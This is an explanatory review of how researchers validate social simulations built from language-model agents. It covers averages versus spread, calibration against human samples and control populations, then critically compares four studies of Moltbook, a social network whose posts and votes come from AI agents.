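The third standard is a control population of agents that differ in one respect. It supports claims about what causes agents' behaviour. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) compares simulated networks whose agents have different mixes of personalities, including one mix calibrated to human population statistics. If the agents in the town split more often when an algorithm ranks their news than when posts appear in chronological order, the ranking affects these agents, but the comparison does not show whether it affects people.

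### How researchers have validated simulations of people

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews how researchers check such simulations. It began as a preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, and is in a journal's 2026 volume. The reviewers found 209 papers through a database search in March 2025 and more through reference lists. They kept 35 studies that aimed to simulate human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents. One person coded all 35, so the review has no measure of agreement between coders.

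The review sorts validation into five kinds: judgement by people or language models, comparison with well-known social patterns, comparison with earlier models, comparison with human data, and internal checks such as changing a setting. It treats the first two as mostly subjective. Subjective validation was the only primary technique in 22 studies. Fifteen of these used nothing else, and the other seven used objective evidence only in a supporting role.

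Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run, and cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that 1,000 runs of a simple simulation with 100 agents would cost $5,000 with OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025. They put the figure for GPT-4.1 at $500,000, but the prices they quote work out to $100,000.

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report better practice. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 20 included at least some sensitivity analysis. But they chose highly cited papers and papers from leading venues, and nine of the 20 had only a partial analysis, which in some cases varied a single factor.

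### Why believable text does not validate a mechanism

Larooij and Törnberg judge simulations by operational validity, meaning whether the output is accurate enough for the model's purpose. Many social media simulations are meant to show how an algorithm changes what spreads, but researchers often validate them by checking whether the posts read like real ones.

Suppose each agent in a simulation has 20 followers who see whatever it shares. If followers pass on 2% of the posts they see, each share leads to an average of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 further shares, and posts soon die out. If they pass on 20%, each share leads to an average of four more, and posts spread rapidly. The wording of the posts could be identical in both cases. To validate the mechanism by which posts spread, researchers would need to compare how often agents share posts, and what prompts them to, with the behaviour of real users.

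Judgements of believability are also unreliable. Untrained people struggle to recognise AI-written text, even though computer analysis finds clear differences between it and human writing, and a language model used as a judge may share the faults of the model it is judging. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the behaviour of simulated users with that of the real users they represent.

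Reproducing a known social pattern is better evidence than believable text, but several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis, Gvirtz and Rathje, 2024), 33,299 chatbots formed communities around a shared language, and the mainly English-speaking ones formed communities around similar content. People also form communities with others like themselves, but the resemblance doesn't show that the chatbots did so for the same reasons.

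### The right average with the wrong spread

If 50 people in a sample of 100 answer 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the other 50 answer 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. If all 100 people in a second sample answer 3, the average is also 3, but the standard deviation is 0. A researcher who compared only the averages would report that the two samples match, even though the first is evenly split between the extremes and the second is unanimous.

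Real comparisons show a milder version of this. *LLMs are Introvert* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 200 people and 200 agents five stories about social conflict, such as discovering that a friend had left them out of a party. When asked whether they would need more information to judge what had happened, people's answers covered the whole five-point scale and peaked at several points, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle. The agents also gave fewer extreme answers than people on most other questions.

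Larger datasets show the same loss of variety. A "mega-study" of digital twins by Peng and co-authors covered 19 preregistered studies. According to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), the twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a median ratio of simulated to human standard deviation of 0.49 for one model, and 28 outcomes on which the simulated answers did not vary at all.

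Wu and colleagues describe such agents as an "average persona". They attribute this to training, which rewards a model for predicting common expressions and so suppresses rare ones. In a game where players guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66 but rarely chose the numbers in between.

The missing spread can change what a population does. In a simple version of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each of five people joins a protest once a certain number of others have joined. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first person starts, the second follows, and so on until all five take part. If all five have a threshold of 2, the average is the same but nobody starts.

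Low spread can also make chance differences look like real effects. If two groups of 200 differ by 0.1 points, the p-value is about 0.32 with a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49. This may help explain a result that Hullman and colleagues cite from simulations of 156 published studies. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence of whether the human study had found one. Simulated effects also tend to be larger than human ones, which probably contributes to the extra significant results.

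Even a sample with the right average and spread may assign the answers to the wrong people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.2 between the twins in the mega-study and their human counterparts. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) compared four models with simpler statistical methods fitted to human data, and no model predicted individual answers better than the best of these methods. The simpler methods need human answers to learn from, so language models may still be useful for questions that nobody has asked yet, although nobody can check their predictions without human answers to those questions.

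### Which claims the evidence allows

Fourteen of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed compared their agents with some human evidence. All 14 compared averages, and nine also compared the spread. Seven of those nine found that the agents varied less than people. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these compared both average and spread.

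Wu and colleagues propose using these two checks to limit what researchers claim from a simulation. If the average matches but the spread is too low, researchers can describe qualitative patterns in the group, but should be cautious about exact proportions and should not interpret the paths of individual agents. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may not support any claims about people.

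The first limit is too generous for some questions. In the protest example, low spread changes the result from everyone joining to nobody joining. Wu and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to match their checks to how much the question depends on variety. Schelling's model, for instance, produces segregation even when all agents have the same preferences, so a simulation of it can use uniform agents.

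AI agents that match people's answers may not match their reactions to a change. *Bias Cascade* (2026) cites research in which choosing models and prompts for their accuracy on individual answers did not consistently improve estimates of an intervention's effects. A simulation meant to test policies therefore needs validation against the effects of real policies or experiments.

### Validation in stages

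A researcher who wants to use agents to study people can begin by reproducing known findings, such as the decline in contributions over a public goods game. Failure is informative, but success is weak evidence, because the model may have read about the result or the researcher may have adjusted the prompt until the numbers fitted. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* reports that only one of 53 studies controlled for such leakage.

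The next stage is to hold the model and prompts fixed and use them to predict findings that were not used to set them up. Hullman and colleagues describe how the developers of Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, tested it both on new participants in familiar experiments and on experiments it had not seen. The second test is harder and more relevant to a researcher with a new question. The findings to be predicted should be unpublished or newer than the model's training data, and should include experiments that found no effect.

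Finally, the researcher publishes predictions for a new experiment and then runs it with people. If the predictions hold across several experiments of one kind, that is a reason to trust the simulation for similar ones. But as Hullman and colleagues point out, success in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in the next.

They prefer statistical calibration for studies that test a hypothesis. The researcher collects human answers from a random sample, has the model predict the same people's answers, and uses the difference to correct a larger simulated sample:

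estimate = average of the large simulated sample + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

Suppose 10,000 simulated answers average 3.6. In a sample of 200 people, the real answers average 3.1 and the model's predictions for the same people average 3.5. The correction is −0.4, which lowers the estimate from 3.6 to 3.2.

Calibration removes the bias, but the gain in precision depends on the correlation r between real and predicted answers. With the best weighting and an unlimited number of simulated answers, a survey of n people is as precise as a survey of n/(1 − r²) people without simulated answers. A survey of 200 people would be as precise as one of 208 at a correlation of 0.2, and as one of 392 at a correlation of 0.7. Agents as inaccurate as the mega-study's twins would barely reduce the number of people a researcher needs to survey.

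### An example of a stated protocol

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to test whether keeping a benchmark's test items and scoring weights secret brings its scores closer to users' satisfaction. Language models play AI companies, funders and a regulator, while fixed rules govern consumers and the media. In the language-model runs, secrecy narrowed the gap on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. The researchers also state what their checks can and can't support.

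Dave and colleagues separate two tasks. To validate the instrument, they label each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored to evidence or simply stipulated. To validate the finding, they compare it with several controls:

- In runs where fixed rules replaced the language models, the direction of change was the same for 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
- In a null condition, benchmarks were secret but kept the same scoring weights. Each gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, whereas the three gaps in the main result widened in all ten language-model runs.
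- Two other language models, with three runs each, served as a further check on the finding.

The checks also show that the result depends little on the agents. In the rule-based runs, the change in scoring weights, which the researchers had set themselves, accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect. Agreement between rules and language models is therefore poor evidence that either behaves like a real company. Dave and colleagues say their evidence falls short of the "gold standard" of predicting new real-world data, and they offer the result only as a hypothesis.

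### People as a standard for deployed agents

Human data is useful even to researchers who study agents in their own right. It comes from outside the simulation, so researchers can't build the expected answer into it. It also helps them judge the strength of behaviours found in both humans and agents, such as conformity. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed early likes and dislikes more than people do. Without the human data, researchers would know that the agents conformed but not whether the tendency was unusually strong. Comparisons with human forums can serve the same purpose for a social network of agents.

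But a deployed system isn't wrong just because it behaves differently from people, as in the earlier example of a prediction market. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) argues that collective patterns among agents deserve study without any claim that agents form societies in the human sense. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) likewise proposes to study agents through observation, planned interventions and theory.

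Resemblance to human behaviour can be harmful. People sell in a panic and favour their friends, and an operator would not want trading agents to do either. To find out whether a shared message board causes panic selling, an operator needs to compare repeated runs of the same agents with and without the board. Human traders cannot serve as the control because they differ from the agents in many other ways.

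The table shows what evidence would justify each kind of claim.

| Claim | Main standard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| People hold this view on average | Human data | Matching averages on withheld questions, or calibration with a new human sample |
| People are divided in this way | Human data | Matching spread and peaks as well as averages |
| A policy would change people's behaviour | Human data | Accurate predictions of real interventions, including ones with no effect |
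| A mechanism can produce this pattern | Theoretical model | The pattern appears with the mechanism and disappears without it, under varied assumptions |
| A design change affects these agents | Control population | Repeated runs with and without the change |
| These agents can safely replace people | Human performance and a control population | Results on the same task, including how often errors coincide |

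The last claim requires comparing the agents' results with people's, not measuring how closely the agents resemble people. Suppose 100 clerks each miss 5% of fraudulent invoices, independently. A fraudster who sends the same invoice to all of them will get it past about five. If 100 identical agents also miss 5% of frauds, but always the same ones, the invoice will get past all of them or none. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so the company would also have to test whether the agents miss the same invoices.

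## What different measures found on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

In most of the studies described so far, researchers chose the agents, the prompts and the rules. Moltbook let them observe agents that other people had set up. The site works like the discussion forum Reddit, with topic communities called "submolts", but AI agents write the posts and comments and cast the votes. Humans are only supposed to watch. Moltbook launched in late January 2026, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, though far fewer ever posted. Meta acquired the site in March. The studies discussed here use data up to 9 March at the latest, so they cover only its first six weeks.

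An agent usually joins through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer. The owner installs instructions from Moltbook, and the agent then regularly downloads a checklist from the site (every 30 minutes from 5 February) and works through it. The agent reads the feed and may comment or post. These agents therefore share part of their prompt, and Moltbook can change that part at any time.

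### Four studies and their verdicts

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, merged ten public datasets and concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on community norms, as people do. Three other studies found less evidence of human-like social behaviour. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found little sustained back-and-forth between agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no sign that taking part changed what agents wrote. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, concluded that Moltbook has all the features of a social network, but that these features don't serve the purposes they serve for people.

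| Study | Period (2026) | Sample | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 agents, 13,875 posts, 115,031 comments | Sustained exchange, from thread depth and reciprocity | Published figures for human networks |
| Li, Li and Zhou | Launch to 8 February | 38,830 authors, 290,251 posts, 1.8 million comments | Socialisation, from changes in what agents wrote after votes and comments | Shuffled votes and randomly chosen posts |
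| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 148,335 agents, 1.0 million posts, 3.2 million comments | Response to rewards, norms, personas and emotion | Shuffled personas, and Reddit for emotion; none for rewards |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,811 authors, 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments | Whether replies, votes and communities work as they do for people | Published human figures, and periods before and after rule changes |

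### Whether upvotes change what agents do

Feng and colleagues identified each agent's most upvoted post and calculated the share of the agent's posts that came after it. Among agents with the most karma, a running total of the approval an agent has received, the share was about 60%. It was lower among agents with less karma, falling to about 35%. The researchers interpret a share above 50% as a sign that the upvotes made the agent post more.

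This test had no baseline, and chance alone would produce part of the pattern. If each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected share of posts that come after it is (n − 1)/2n, which is 33% for an agent with three posts and 49% for one with 50. Agents with very little karma tend to have few posts, so their share would be low even if upvotes had no effect.

Timing could explain the 60%. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earliest quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, while the latest quarter received 1.9. Early arrivals had longer to collect votes and perhaps less competition. If an agent's own early posts had the same advantages, most of its posts would come after its most popular one even if popularity did not encourage it to post more.

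Feng and colleagues also report that agents' posts became less similar to their stated personas after the most popular post, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity fell during agents' first week anyway, and the researchers didn't check what happened after an ordinary post. A wave of automated posts could also explain the drop. On 9 February, 96% of posts were commands in mbc-20, a token-trading system. An agent that joined in would have posted less like its persona regardless of upvotes.

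Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten. In each block they picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and measured how the next block differed in meaning from both:

net progress = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts

If the distance from unpopular posts rises by 0.03 and the distance from popular posts falls by 0.05, net progress is 0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.08. The researchers shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same, and both centred on zero.

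This test is better because it has a baseline, but it only measures whether agents imitate their successes, and they might post more after a success without imitating it. It also covers only agents with at least 20 posts, while the average author in the dataset wrote about seven. So the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but the evidence that upvotes make agents post more is weak.

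The studies also seem to disagree about whether agents influence one another. Feng and colleagues describe conflict as contagious, because 13.7% of comments were hostile under hostile posts and 3.6% under other posts. Li, Li and Zhou compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and found no shift towards the post it had commented on. The first result concerns immediate reactions and the second concerns lasting change, so both could be true. A provocative topic could also draw hostile comments without any contagion.

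### Norms, topics and complaints

To look for norms, Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each of 189 submolts and had an LLM judge read ten typical posts from each group. In 69% of the submolts, the judge found at least one group with a clear shared format. The judge agreed almost perfectly with a simple text search for token commands, which shows that it can recognise a machine-made template. But the agents may not have learned these formats from one another, because agents with the same instructions would also produce posts in the same format.

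Zerhoudi and colleagues instead sorted posts into 13 topics. They classed 92.5% of 863 communities as "melting pots", meaning that the entropy of each community's topic distribution was at least 2. If they used base-2 logarithms, a community with posts divided evenly among four topics would qualify. A community can also have a fixed format and mixed topics, so the two findings may both be true.

The results also depend on the choice of categories. In the philosophy submolt, Li, Ma and colleagues classed 73% of posts as reflections on consciousness and identity, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the most common topic was AI and technology. A post about whether an AI is conscious could count as on topic in the first scheme and off topic in the second.

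Feng and colleagues examined 886 posts about the token wave in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and classed 34% as complaints. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforce norms, and report that posts received only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes. Agents evidently complained in writing but rarely downvoted. Neither study tested whether the complaints changed the offenders' behaviour.

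### Why reciprocity ranges from 1% to 20%

Estimates of reciprocity, the share of ties that run in both directions, differ widely. Holtz reports 19.7%, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, Feng and colleagues 2.9% and Price and colleagues 1.0%.

Estimates of reciprocity differ partly because the studies count ties differently. Suppose A writes a post, B comments on it and A replies to B. Holtz includes replies to comments, so there is a tie in each direction and reciprocity is 100%. Price and colleagues could collect only comments made directly on posts, so they would record one tie and a reciprocity of 0%. They would record a mutual tie only if A also commented on a post by B.

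Missing data also lowers the estimate. If a dataset contains a random fraction p of all ties, each recorded tie has a probability p of appearing with its reverse, where one exists. Therefore

observed reciprocity = p × true reciprocity

Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts up to 8 February, about 7% as many as Li, Li and Zhou's dataset contains for almost the same period. Their data also included at most 100 comments per post, and they warn that heavily commented accounts are probably better connected than measured. Because the gaps aren't random, dividing by p would not recover the true figure.

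Results also depend on the period studied. Holtz studied about 6,000 agents over three and a half days, and two agents are less likely to meet again as a site grows. The share of posts that received any comment was 95% in the data ending on 31 January, 81% in the data ending on 8 February, and 34% and 40% in the two longer datasets, which include the token wave.

The human figures are not ideal baselines either. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure is based on follows and theirs on replies. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of network, built from comments on a newly launched human forum.

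### Two networks from one dataset

Price and colleagues built two networks. In the co-participation network, two agents have a tie if both posted in the same submolt. In the comment network, a tie runs from a commenter to the author of the post.

A submolt with k posting agents creates k(k − 1)/2 co-participation ties, so five agents create 10 ties and 5,000 create about 12.5 million. The co-participation network had about 32 million ties among 10,191 agents because so many of them posted in the "general" submolt. The comment network linked only 108,512 pairs among 14,067 agents.

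The co-participation network divided into communities more cleanly than the comment network. Modularity, which measures this division, was 0.65 for co-participation, after the researchers had removed the weakest 90% of ties, and 0.30 for comments. About 35% of co-participation ties crossed community boundaries, compared with 70% of comment ties. A researcher who had only the co-participation network might conclude that agents keep to their own groups, but the comment network alone might suggest that they mix freely.

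Filtering affects the results just as much. Modularity in the co-participation network was 0.39 among the 100 best-connected agents and 0.90 when the researchers left out submolts with more than 100 members. The higher value is almost guaranteed, because all members of a small submolt are tied to each other and so form a community automatically. Two agents with such a tie may never have read each other's posts, so the comment network is better for claims about interaction.

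### Who or what was posting

Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report on a security flaw, which implied that Moltbook had little or no way to check whether a human or an agent operated an account. They therefore avoid claims about intent. Holtz could not verify that agents had written all the content. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Ning Li, which used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour and found that people had started many of the viral phenomena. The main figures in all four studies in the table include any posts that people wrote or dictated.

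One owner may also run many agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents. Only eight of these had more than one agent, and the researchers concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of the X accounts had a default picture and no description, and the median number of followers was zero. One person could have opened many such accounts. Price and colleagues found a cluster of 14 agents, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, that promoted the same cryptocurrency in the same few submolts. If they have one owner, a researcher should not count them as 14 independent observations.

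Some accounts may not use a language model. One of the most active made 58,995 posts and comments, a median of 0.012 seconds apart. It was probably a script sending prepared text rather than an agent reading and replying. In Holtz's data, 34% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16% of all messages.

Even the basic counts are uncertain. Feng and colleagues count 356,389 token posts on 9 February, more than twice the peak of 148,897 posts a day that Zerhoudi and colleagues report for 11–12 February. Researchers also can't see who cast each vote or what each agent's feed contained, so they can't rule out that a post attracted comments because the site displayed it prominently. For most agents, they don't know the model, the owner's prompt or the contents of any memory.

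### Changes to the shared instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and compared agents' behaviour before and after each. On 8 February, the site limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day. Their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, which the researchers attribute to the limit.

That explanation doesn't fit the details well. New agents still averaged 3.6 posts, above the limit, but only 0.4 comments, far below it. The token wave peaked at about the same time, and accounts that exist to issue token commands have no reason to comment, so a change in who was joining probably explains much of the drop.

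The researchers conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. However, one of their main examples is a written instruction rather than a technical limit. A redesign around 1 March told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", after which posting fell by 48%.

The same analysis found that 91% of authors whose posts received comments never commented in their own threads. This result matters more for the other studies, because the checklist never told agents to look for replies to their own posts until that redesign. The lack of conversation may therefore reflect the checklist rather than how language models behave together. Authors were no more active in their threads four days after the redesign, but that is too short a period to settle the question.

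### What holds up, and what an experiment would add

The most robust finding is that conversations were shallow. In the first days, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and over six weeks, 85.6% of threads with comments contained no reply to a comment. This finding appears in separately collected datasets and doesn't depend on a comparison with humans. Attention was also very unequal by every measure, but the figures varied. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes in one dataset and 43.5% of upvotes on posts in another.

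Support is mixed for a third finding, that agents' profiles are only weakly related to what they post. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile, but many agents posted only in the general submolt, the default community in the instructions. Feng and colleagues provide better evidence. They set a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly paired profiles and texts exceed. When they paired texts with their own authors' profiles, only 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments exceeded it.

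Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The researchers infer that the agents lack a shared memory, but the study had no comparison posts on other subjects, so agents may instead have ignored the accounts that asked.

A randomised experiment could settle the dispute about upvotes. In 2013, Lev Muchnik and co-authors randomly added votes to content on a website for people, and found that a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Researchers could add upvotes to randomly chosen Moltbook posts and compare how much their authors wrote afterwards, and on what subjects. Random assignment would balance the groups for arrival time, earlier popularity and human involvement. Showing the extra votes to the author without moving the post up the feed would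 separate the effect of the reward from that of greater visibility.

A second experiment could run several separate copies of the site, giving agents on some copies a checklist that includes looking for replies and agents on the others one that doesn't. If both groups shared a site, they would talk to each other, and the effect could spread to the control group. If threads grew longer only where the checklist mentioned replies, the shallow conversations on Moltbook would be a result of its instructions.
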